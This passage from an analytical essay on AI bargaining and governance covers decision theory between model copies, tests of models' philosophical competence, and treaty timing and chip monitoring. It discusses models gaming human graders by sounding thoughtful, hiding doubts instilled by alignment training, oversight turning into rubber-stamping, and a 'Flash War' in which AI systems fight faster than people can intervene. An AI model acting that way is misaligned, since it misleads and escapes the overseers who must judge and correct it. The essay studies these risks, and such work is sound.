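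How much this matters to firms depends on $r$. Suppose two negotiators run on the same model with different instructions and make the same choice 90 percent of the time. An evidential reasoner expects 0.8 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting. If the negotiators come from different suppliers and match only 60 percent of the time, it expects 0.2 from cooperating and 0.8 from defecting, so both kinds of reasoner defect. Models do seem to respond to information about similarity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that signals of similarity can lead them to cooperate. It measured similarity partly by how often two models gave the same answer to questions about Newcomb's problem and similar problems. Two random guessers would agree about 34 percent of the time.

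### Why training may not supply the skill

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026). Claude could test each attempt at a shorter proof because Lean can check any version, but nothing equivalent can check an argument about what counts as a threat.

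AI's mathematical results of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence about philosophy than they might seem. They do suggest that AI can help with any part of bargaining that people can state exactly, such as the open problems about programs that read each other. But even mathematicians have trouble checking whether someone has found the right concept. In the interview *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discuss how it can take a century to confirm the value of a conceptual breakthrough. A philosopher points out in Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) that philosophers also have no agreed list of important open questions for a model to work through.

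Without a checker, developers have to rely on people to grade philosophical answers. Dai worries that it will be easier for models to game human judgement than to make real progress. For example, a model could earn high marks by sounding thoughtful and favouring the grader's school of thought. Replacing the human grader with an AI judge is cheaper, but *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* (2026) warns that this would pull the model towards the judge's existing views.

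The same essay suggests that training on checkable answers may damage philosophical ability. A model that gets no reward for admitting ignorance learns to guess. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33 percent of factual questions about people, compared with 16 percent for its predecessor, o1. In philosophy the right response is often that nobody knows or that the question is confused, and a model trained this way might give that response too rarely. This is a hypothesis, because nobody seems to have compared the philosophical work of one model at different stages of training. But the training also teaches models to keep a long argument coherent and check its steps, which philosophy requires.

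Alignment training could cause a different problem. Dai argues in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* that a model trained to be certain it should serve human values may suppress any reasoning that casts doubt on this, or hide the doubts it has. Either would be a flaw in a model that advises people on whose interests should count.

Training can even settle a philosophical question by accident. In the experiment with Kimi K2.6, researchers gave the model 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma between copies, with stories such as two market traders choosing whether to cut prices. The model tried each version 16 times per training step, and the researchers scored each attempt by how it would do on average against the other 15. Against the same opponents, a defector always scores more than a cooperator, so the training strengthened the reasoning that led to defection.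 But when a share $q$ of the attempts cooperate, the average score is

$$q(2q-1) + (1-q)(2q) = q.$$

By rewarding whichever attempts scored best, the training thus pushed the average score towards zero.

After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a set of 130 questions about such problems, 24 of its answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, Kimi said "yes" 18 times out of 20, up from 0. But merely mentioning LessWrong, an online forum whose members mostly favour cooperating, was enough to change its view, and it never agreed that the forum recommends irrational behaviour in this case.

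The training used a scoring rule and gave Kimi no new argument for causal decision theory. If the researchers had scored each attempt as though its twin had made the same choice, they would have rewarded cooperation. They caution that they designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe. Ordinary training would probably push less consistently in one direction, and developers might easily reverse the effect. Still, a company could change how its AI negotiator treats other systems without noticing that it had taken a position on decision theory.

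Some philosophers would expect AI's progress in other fields to carry over to philosophy. Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another. Dai replies that mathematics has formal foundations and science has at least an idealised rule for learning from data, called Solomonoff induction, but philosophy has nothing comparable. Another participant in the same online discussion argued that an AI system that believed 2 + 2 = 5 wouldn't be able to do much, but one with a terrible moral theory might never encounter anything that corrected it.

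Bargaining corrects AI systems to some extent, because systems that clash lose deals. That may be enough for supply contracts, since a company signs thousands of them, but a contest over advanced AI might provide only one clash to learn from.

Testing a model on familiar cases may also fail to reveal a mistake. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, describes part of a philosopher's work as clarifying how human concepts apply to unusual cases. A model might use the word "threat" as people do in every ordinary dispute, but apply it in a way they would reject when two AI systems exchange source code.

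### How models do on the tests

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with better general abilities and a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to one-box. In 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported an informal test in which every model one-boxed. A later University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers from 15 leading models to 64 problems. On average, 84 percent of the answers favoured the evidential choice.

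Professional philosophers are far less united and lean the other way. In a 2020 survey, about 39 percent would take both boxes, more than would take one. The models may have found the right answer, but they may also have absorbed the views of people who write about the problem online, or learned that human raters like answers that sound cooperative.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, gives some reason to suspect imitation. All seven models in the test one-boxed in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the sums are $1,000 and $1 million. The tester then cut the larger sum to $1,001. DeepSeek and Grok both assumed a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time and calculated that one-boxing would earn about $991 on average and two-boxing about $1,010. DeepSeek then took both boxes, but Grok still took one.

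Grok's answer, which the essay calls the more principled one, looks more like an error. At 99 percent accuracy, evidential and causal reasoners would both take two boxes. Followers of *functional decision theory* would too. In this third approach, popular on LessWrong, an agent chooses as if setting the output of every copy or prediction of its own reasoning. One-boxing yields more on average only if the predictor is right more than 99.95 percent of the time. Grok may have learned which answer people like to see without learning when it applies, though a single conversation is weak evidence.

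Models do much better on questions with a definite answer. The safety group Redwood Research built DTBench, a benchmark with 407 such questions and the 130 questions about attitudes that the Kimi researchers used. One of the 407 asks whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A mask can help someone who would take both boxes on seeing the money, because without one the predictor would foresee that choice and leave the large sum out.

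*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of these questions correctly. Random guessing scores 40 percent, according to Epoch AI. The best models evidently know what each theory recommends in almost any situation, but a principal can't learn from this which theory its negotiator should follow. The 130 attitude questions come closer to addressing that choice, but they have no right answers and so can't be scored.

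Cooper and colleagues' index combines DTBench with two harder tests. In the larger, which makes up 60 percent of the index, models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and the test compares their ratings with those of experts. The other checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to two claims both being true than to one of them being true. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index.

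A perfect score is unrealistic because the experts don't entirely agree with each other. Epoch AI reports an estimated ceiling of 85 for rating arguments. With 100 on the other two tests, the highest realistic score on the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues roughly estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling for rating arguments around August 2027.

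This is progress on something that previously had no measure, but perfect scores would show less than they might appear to. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments, so a perfect score would mean that a model judges arguments much as Cooper does. A model with better judgement than Cooper would lose marks where the two disagreed. Consistency is necessary for good reasoning but doesn't guarantee it, because someone can hold a consistent set of false beliefs. And a model that describes the right policy in a multiple-choice test may not follow it in a negotiation.

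### The case for optimism

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research group Forethought. The essay gives about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and argues that even if they couldn't, AI would probably come closer than people do. The blogger thinks AI already answers philosophical questions better than most undergraduates, though not as well as a doctoral student.

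One argument that AI systems could handle philosophy is that it requires few experiments, so a large supply of machine reasoning could produce results quickly. Dai has also called this plausible. Another argument is an analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproduction and still left them able to work out some philosophical truths. Developers who aim directly at philosophical ability should be able to do better. The analogy is encouraging, but it depends on developers recognising philosophical ability well enough to aim at it.

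One of the essay's plans, the "escalating ladder", depends on that. Philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach, until the systems are somewhat better than their graders. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on the common experience that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. But a good argument has to survive objections, including those nobody has thought of yet. One participant in the discussion of Williamson compared this to chess, where confirming that a move is best can be as hard as finding it.

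In a September 2026 discussion at Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. The discussion also covered the danger that graders who reject conclusions that seem weird to people would lock in something mediocre. Random errors might cancel out over many generations, but the earliest graders would pass on any prejudice they shared to every later generation.

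The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested a method that doesn't rely on human graders. Developers would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways. Some might rely on intuitions about particular cases, while others gave more weight to simple general principles. Developers would then test which approach does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and use that approach to answer philosophical questions. This would eliminate many bad habits of reasoning, but it wouldn't help developers choose between the two reasoners in the dilemma between copies, because both would make identical forecasts.

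Bentham's Bulldog admits that any of these plans could fail, and suggests using several and trusting the answers they agree on. Agreement is good evidence only if the systems reached it independently. In the Kimi researchers' test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as correct 100 times out of 100. Rival companies developed the two models, but probably trained them on many of the same web pages.

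Another reason for optimism is that people would notice if their AI systems were bad at philosophy and would refuse to rely on them, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. Dai replies in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* that leaders will hold back an AI system because of a danger they can see, but most non-philosophers can't see philosophical problems at all, so leaders may deploy the system while those problems remain. Dai also thinks that societies can probably recover from bad economic advice, whereas a bad answer to a philosophical question could become permanent if people used AI to lock it in.

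Dai returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with Forethought, which covered whether AI's philosophical and strategic ability must lag dangerously behind its ability in science and mathematics, and whether a good future needs philosophers to converge or only needs well-designed institutions. For the bargaining problem, institutions look more promising than convergence, because rivals who disagree about fairness can still share a hotline and an inspection system. However, they would need some agreement on what a threat is to design a rule against threats.

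Elsewhere, Dai has partly changed emphasis and now thinks that if nobody can pause AI development, good strategic advice from AI may matter more than good philosophy, because people are terrible at strategy too. An AI adviser good at strategy could tell its principal which questions to ask. Both the principal and the public would still need some way to judge the advice.

### Unknown answers or undecided values

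Some critics think Dai is looking for answers that don't exist. One reader of Dai's 2023 post suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. On this view, people who disagree about whose interests count haven't yet decided what to care about, and greater intelligence can't find the answer for them because there is no fact to discover.

This seems at least partly right about fairness and about whose interests count. It is less convincing about commitment, where a mistake can leave a party worse off by its own standards. Decision theory falls in between. The two reasoners in the dilemma between copies both want points but disagree about what it means to choose well, and a critic could call even that disagreement a matter of taste.

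If the critics are right, AI systems can't get these questions wrong the way they might get a proof wrong, but that makes the questions harder to delegate. As another reader replied, people would have to decide which approaches they endorse before handing power to systems smarter than themselves. A negotiator will behave in some way when it meets a copy of itself, even if its principal hasn't thought about it, and Kimi's behaviour depended on a scoring rule. Rivals would also need to make compatible choices, as they do with rules for dividing gains.

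### What would justify trust

Since people will do much of the grading, researchers should first find out how easily a model can fool the graders. They could plant flaws in half of a set of arguments, have the model defend them all, and see whether experts can tell which ones are flawed. If the experts do little better than chance, high marks from them are no evidence that the model reasons well.

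The history of philosophy offers a few checks that don't depend on a grader's taste. Many philosophers once thought that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples, which nearly everyone in the field accepted. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1963 and ask it what is wrong with the definition. A model that found Gettier's objection on its own would have done real philosophy. There are few such episodes, though, and hardly any concern bargaining.

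Developers could also compare snapshots of one model from before and after each kind of training, as *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* proposes. Some of its suggested questions wrongly treat an open problem as settled, to test whether the model objects. These questions need regular updating in case the problems are solved. In one, for example, the model is asked to find the error that makes the Riemann hypothesis false. For a model that negotiates, the more important test is whether its views on commitment or cooperation change after training that contained no relevant argument. If they do, its principal has no reason to treat those views as the result of good reasoning.

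Agreement among models would be stronger evidence if their training data differed. Researchers could leave discussions of Newcomb's problem out of the training data for several models and see what each one concludes when given the problem.

A principal would also need to know that the system acts on its stated views. In the dilemma between copies, a system that claims to reason evidentially should cooperate with partners that match its choices 90 percent of the time and defect against those that match 60 percent. It should do so even when real money is at stake or the word "copy" never appears. Researchers could then test the system on bargaining games that no model has seen before, in which early commitments sometimes help and sometimes cause a clash, and check whether it can tell when each will happen.

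No company or government has adopted such a standard, and the lack of one would matter even if governments agreed to pause. Dai has suggested ending a first pause only when people know how to build aligned AI that is competent in philosophy and strategy. Two rival governments that accepted this condition would still have to agree on when somebody had met it.

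## Deciding what must be settled before advanced AI and what can be left to it

Governments could avoid many of these arguments if they could leave the bargaining problem to AI systems that are better at it than people. Several researchers suggested roughly this in the online discussion of the Production Web essay, which Critch published in March 2021. They thought coordination mattered, but that AI systems could help arrange it once each system reliably served its principal.

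### Why the problem might solve itself

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, pointed out that principals with aligned AI could ask it to design cooperative AI. Even a system built without cooperation in mind would have a reason to rebuild itself as a cooperative one if it saw even a small chance that its rivals would do the same. Kosoy called this plausible and thought it needed more research.

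The argument works best in a prisoner's dilemma. There, a system can turn itself into a program like DUPOC, which cooperates only after proving that the other side will. The system can then gain from a cooperative rival, and no rival can exploit it. But when two firms must choose between oversight standards A and B, their systems can both aim to cooperate and still commit to different standards.

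Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to the story itself. In the Production Web, companies keep securing factories and electricity for their machines while people run out of water and oxygen. Christiano asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders wouldn't put the same effort into keeping them alive. He considered an automated chief executive simply misaligned if it keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, that the chief executive in his story is aligned enough to obey the order to move faster, and that the harm comes from that order.

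Part of this disagreement is about what a word means. Both men expected companies to put such systems in charge, since Christiano thought many customers would be reasonably happy with an AI system that pleased the board and passed the best available audits. They disagreed about the remedy, and another participant suggested that this might depend on how hard it is for a board to check its system. If a small team can do the check in a couple of days, a company that skips it is choosing speed, and an agreement among companies would help. If the check takes a large part of the effort of training the system, better alignment methods would help more.

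Carl Shulman argued that the great powers could strike the necessary bargain. In 2021 he put the combined economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of about $130 trillion for the world. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown and be cautious while staying ahead of everyone else. If their AI advisers did not lie about an approaching catastrophe, leaders would learn that an unregulated race would probably kill them too. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders protect their own lives, and contrasted it with climate policy, which depends more on concern for others.

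He conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also said the situation could change if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

### What caution costs

Christiano supported his case with an example in which most of the world reinvests 99 percent of its income and one small party reinvests only 95 percent, because it spends more on people. He said that by the time the world economy had grown 10,000-fold, the party's share would have fallen by about half.

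The loss is smaller than that if growth is proportional to saving. When the world has grown by a factor $G$, a party that saves a fraction $s$ while others save $S$ keeps

$$G^{\,s/S-1} = 10{,}000^{-0.04/0.99} \approx 0.69$$

of its original share. It loses 31 percent of its share and ends up nearly 6,900 times richer than it began. The economy would have to grow about 28-million-fold before the share fell by half. So on these assumptions Christiano's point is stronger than he made it.

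But Christiano's example covers only what a party spends, and Critch's boards fall behind because their meetings slow the company down. Suppose the cautious party saves as much as everyone else, but oversight lowers the return on its investments by 10 percent. After the same 10,000-fold growth, it keeps $10{,}000^{-0.1}$, or 40 percent, of its original share. If oversight lowers the return by 30 percent, it keeps 6 percent. Christiano would probably blame these losses on poor alignment, since a board that could fully trust its system wouldn't need the meetings. His example therefore describes a world where oversight no longer slows companies much, while Critch was worried about the years before that.

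The example also assumes that rich and poor parties get the same return on what they save. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, which could let the biggest country pull away from the others. If two economies start at the same size, and their growth rates rise in proportion to their own output, a small difference in saving can become a large difference in size. When an economy that saves 99 percent has grown 10,000-fold, one that saves 95 percent has grown only about 25-fold. Forethought calls the simple version of this scenario unrealistic in many respects. The first objection it considers is that countries trade, whereas the simple version makes each country's growth depend only on its own output. Still, a small cost of caution is harmless only if getting slightly ahead doesn't itself make a party grow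 faster.

Christiano thought war would take resources from people far faster than a difference in saving could. He added that if war was the main danger, it was important to think about the treaties that people, or machines acting for them, would need to prevent it. Critch wanted researchers to study something close to this.

### Losses too small to raise an alarm

In Shulman's account, leaders act when they see a catastrophe coming. Critch replied with a story in which leaders never see a good moment to act. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a faction comes to care more about efficient business than about people. It makes A more productive, but so gradually that the leaders of A and B never meet to restrain it. By the time A's advantage threatens B, A's leaders have little power over the faction, so B encourages a similar faction of its own.

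If governments intervene only when a single change removes more than 5 percent of people's control over the economy, twenty changes that each remove 3 percent of what remains would leave people with $0.97^{20}$, or 54 percent, of their original control without any government intervening. An honest adviser could prevent this by reporting the total loss as well as the latest one, provided that someone asks for the total and can still act on it when it looks alarming. Advisers are therefore most useful if leaders decide in advance how much total loss they will accept, while they still have the power to enforce the limit.

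Christiano pressed Critch on why the efficient factions would win. Critch drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values coordinate more easily than groups with mixed ones, so the factions in A and B might work together against their own societies. Christiano found this hard to believe, because an American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese manufacturers would lose business to an American competitor that sold them. This is a good objection to the idea that the factions would ally, but the gradual loss of control doesn't require an alliance, because B only has to copy whatever made A faster.

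David Krueger, Critch's co-author on the 2020 research agenda, has since argued that alignment would not prevent people from gradually losing power. A perfectly obedient system might still tell its principal that a successor it could build would have only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. A principal who fears losing to a rival might accept that risk. If five generations each took that gamble, the chance that all five successors were aligned would be $0.9^5$, or about 59 percent. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt found a model of this sort reasonable but asked why both rivals couldn't survive. If they could, the gamble would be a bargaining failure, because each rival would take it only out of fear that the other would.

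In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance this century that rival cultures would race each other to extinction in this way. Shulman did not give an estimate in reply.

### A flash war between aligned systems

Jesse Clifton, whose research agenda helped to start the field, answered Shulman with a version of Critch's "Flash War" in which nobody is reckless and every system is mostly aligned. Two governments hand most military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing that the systems are very good at making them. Each system commits to respond instantly to certain provocations. It tells its government about these commitments and sincerely argues that they are the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe. Then something triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for people to intervene, or people decide their best chance is to keep trusting the system. The systems keep fighting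 because they bargain badly and remain unsure how determined the other side is.

Shulman thought the weak point was the decision to hand over control so completely. An AI system powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction shouldn't be very bad at forecasting the danger of doing so. Bargaining problems might still lead to mutual destruction, but the advisers should have warned their governments how likely that was.

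Clifton was less sure that leaders would notice the weakness. They might see a system outperform people in many fields and assume that it was also better at managing a conflict. Competition would discourage them from testing it more thoroughly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. It is easier to imagine leaders overrating AI in this way now than in 2021, because a government that has watched AI help to prove the Riemann hypothesis may find it hard to believe that the same system is a poor judge of an enemy's resolve. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 was restrained until the researchers added a deadline, so a government that tested its AI adviser without a deadline could miss how it behaves under one.

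A good track record is also hard to establish in conflict. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, discusses how officers decide whether to trust military AI. For a system that tracks supplies, they can check the quality of its data and its performance in different settings. This evidence helps least when a system drafts plans or judges what an enemy intends, because nobody can know the truth beforehand and people may still dispute it afterwards. Even a plan that fails may have been the best one available. Shulman's argument depends on forecasts of this kind, although a long series of forecasts about smaller crises would give leaders something to check.

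Keeping a person in charge of the final decision might not be enough. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that supervision of autonomous weapons turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, because people tend to defer to machines and have little time to decide. Armed forces also find it harder to restore human control once they have bought equipment designed to work without it. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez that nobody has a good answer for how to end a war fought at superhuman speed.

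Clifton's story requires several mistakes in a row, and honest systems would give leaders chances to avoid each of them. But he also argued that if leaders turn out to be good at judging whether their systems can handle conflict, that may be because researchers had already built realistic simulations, tools for examining how a system reasons about its rivals, and accepted ways of settling disputes. Somebody has to do that work before governments hand over the decisions, which weakens the case for waiting.

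### What developers can settle more easily than their successors

Another reason to act early is that today's developers may bargain better than the systems they build. Torges argues that more capable systems might inherit incompatible assumptions or bargaining rules from their developers, either by accident or because a developer fixed them to gain an advantage. The systems could then disagree even about how to choose a better rule. Torges thinks many systems might avoid this by reasoning together about what a sensible rule would look like, but he sees no guarantee that training will produce systems inclined to do so.

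Developers are also still unsure which arrangement would favour them, and Torges expects ordinary human biases to help them agree. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains. In the earlier example of two firms choosing between standards A and B, a firm gets 4 from its own preferred standard, 3 from the other and 1 if they fail to agree. A firm that holds out for its own standard risks losing 2 to gain 1, so it should hold out only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to give way. If its managers feel losses twice as strongly as gains, they will want to be more than 80 percent sure. An AI system without this bias would take the risk more often.

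Human bargainers have disadvantages as well. Antitrust law makes it risky for American developers to agree on a joint slowdown, and developers may not see the bargaining problem at all. If they never do, Torges suggests, rival laboratories might release early systems that interact badly, adjust them until the trouble stops, and carry the improvements into more powerful ones. This could work if AI advances slowly and in small steps, but probably not if the first serious clash comes between systems that can do great damage.

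Shulman doubted that technical research on groups of AI systems would help much, because smart aligned systems could do it later and because the more important coordination problems come earlier, between people, while they are developing AI. His position therefore supports leaving the mathematics to AI but starting talks between Washington and Beijing early. Christiano defended early work on alignment on the grounds that research fields are hard to expand quickly and that fast progress leaves little time to solve a problem just before the solution is needed. Both reasons also apply to research on bargaining.

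Acting early is also risky, because a principal that settles its demands now may be joining a commitment race. Clifton has suggested committing to a procedure instead. A party could promise to work out a shared description of the situation with any future bargaining partner, using the best knowledge they have then, and to divide the gains by a rule such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote Plan A, liked the idea but was wary because he had seen other commitments that looked good turn out to be dangerous. He asked what would happen if an otherwise reasonable partner refused to agree on a description. Clifton proposed an exception for a partner whose reasons for refusing survive careful scrutiny, but he wasn't sure how to build one, and the promise would be weaker if a clever rival could argue its way into the exception.

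### What delay would foreclose

Some opportunities will last longer than others. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He judges five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- more efficient training algorithms;
- new kinds of AI that need far less computing power;
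- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help.

He rates another six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them. He rates only four as reversible, and three of those are political: governments refuse inspections, AI companies lobby successfully against limits, and nobody is willing to punish a violation. The fourth is the discovery of ways to defeat chip monitoring.

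These ratings suggest preparing for inspections first, even while the political prospects for a treaty are poor. A government that rejects inspections today can accept them after a frightening accident, but by then it may not be able to find the chips.

Building a dangerous model is hard to reverse because running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the result. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. If two rivals regretted building such a model and really did delete it, neither could prove the deletion to the other.

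Limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The largest site that the draft treaty from Barnett's institute leaves unmonitored would need about 2,000 years to match the biggest training runs of 2025. After about seven years of progress at the slow rate, such a site could train an equally capable model in one year, because $3^7 \approx 2{,}200$. At the fast rate, it could do so after less than two years of progress. A limit that is safe when governments sign the treaty might therefore fail within one presidential term, unless the treaty also restricts research.

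Barnett's ratings are judgements, and his institute wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. He also defines a catastrophically dangerous model very broadly, to include any model that someone could modify to help substantially in developing a harmful one. Some existing models may already qualify. He acknowledges that nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many or identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could answer that an argument with no threshold would have justified acting at any time in the past decade. This objection is stronger against a halt than against most of what Barnett proposes for now, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These measures cost relatively little and would be useful even if no treaty followed. But preparing openly for a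 ban could backfire, because states that expect one may stockpile chips.

The tasks of bargaining can be sorted in the same way, by asking what a later agreement could still repair.

| Task | Could people repair it later? | What to settle early | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | No, if they are truly binding | A ban on irrevocable demands, or a shared procedure | The terms of particular bargains |
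| Trained bargaining habits | Yes, while people can still retrain the systems | Joint tests of rival systems | Refinements that AI can help to find |
| Verification | With difficulty, once untracked chips have spread | A chip register and monitoring devices | Exact limits and inspection schedules |
| Number of parties | With difficulty | Who may obtain chip-making equipment and dangerous models | Terms for countries that join later |
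| Reliance on AI advice | Only while people can still overrule it | Tests of philosophical competence and of behaviour in a crisis | Most of the questions people then put to it |

It may be possible to correct AI systems' bargaining habits for a while after release. Clifton has suggested that the overseers of rival systems could retrain them together in simulated crises even after deployment. Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible but expected rivals to distrust such a proposal unless someone made a special effort. Without joint retraining, the systems would first meet in a real dispute, having learned different habits from different partners. Torges notes that most experiments with economic games find less cooperation between people from different cultures than between people from the same culture, but he considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers may explain the difference.

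An agreement is harder to sustain with more parties because any of them might cheat. If each party independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 90 percent with two parties and 36 percent with twenty. Barnett thinks the United States and China could still reach an agreement and bring in their allies. This would become harder if more countries developed leading models or fewer countries followed either power. He recommends keeping chips in large data centres and renting out remote access, so that small countries and firms can benefit without owning the hardware. Those countries and firms would then depend on foreign owners who could cut them off, which is a good reason to settle their access rights at the same time.

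Much of the remaining work can wait for advanced AI, which should be able to compare thousands of possible treaty clauses, find errors in an inspection scheme, or prove how two programs will behave. People can check many of the results. Doing all of this by hand now would occupy scarce researchers with the part of the problem that AI is most likely to make easy.

### How much time is left

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues from revenue. He says that automating the whole economy would be worth something like $40 trillion a year, and that AI as capable as people would arrive well before its makers earned that much. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. It would pass $10 trillion in autumn 2030 if it tripled every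 year, or in early 2033 if it doubled every year. Revenue is an indirect measure of ability, and neither trend has to continue. Anthropic's recent growth would take it to $10 trillion in two years, but Kokotajlo doesn't expect that growth to last.

The record of past forecasts suggests taking the earlier dates seriously. Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. People with a strong record of forecasting other subjects had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most, but predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of that year. They reached 94 percent by September. AI experts did better than the public but still underestimated progress. Company leaders expected slightly too much, so the record doesn't support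 simply accepting the most dramatic forecast.

AI is also beginning to speed up its own development. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the exact share is uncertain because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But Barnett warns that limits on human researchers will help far less once AI can automate research. A rise this large in six months leaves little time to design and negotiate them.

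The preparations that take longest may already be late. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure devices for monitoring chips would take two to five years to develop. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between 2029 and 2032, and the devices would still need to be widely installed. As in Gan's model, delay also shortens the response window, because a later agreement starts with more computing power already in place.

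Shulman's assumption that only a few parties matter is weakening too. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best model anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for hacking skills. Unreleased closed models are further ahead, and only a few firms and states can train a leading model or run millions of copies of it. Shulman's great powers could therefore still agree to limit training. But if they discovered that a closed model available to the public was dangerous, they might have only a few months before anyone with a small cluster could run something similar.

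An early agreement between the United States and China on which models nobody may release openly would preserve more of their later choices than most other terms, because no government can recall a published model. It would disadvantage outside researchers and poorer countries, which rely on open models. Both powers would also have to take part. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the closed ones, so if China alone stopped releasing such models, the lag between open and closed models would grow only from three months to six.
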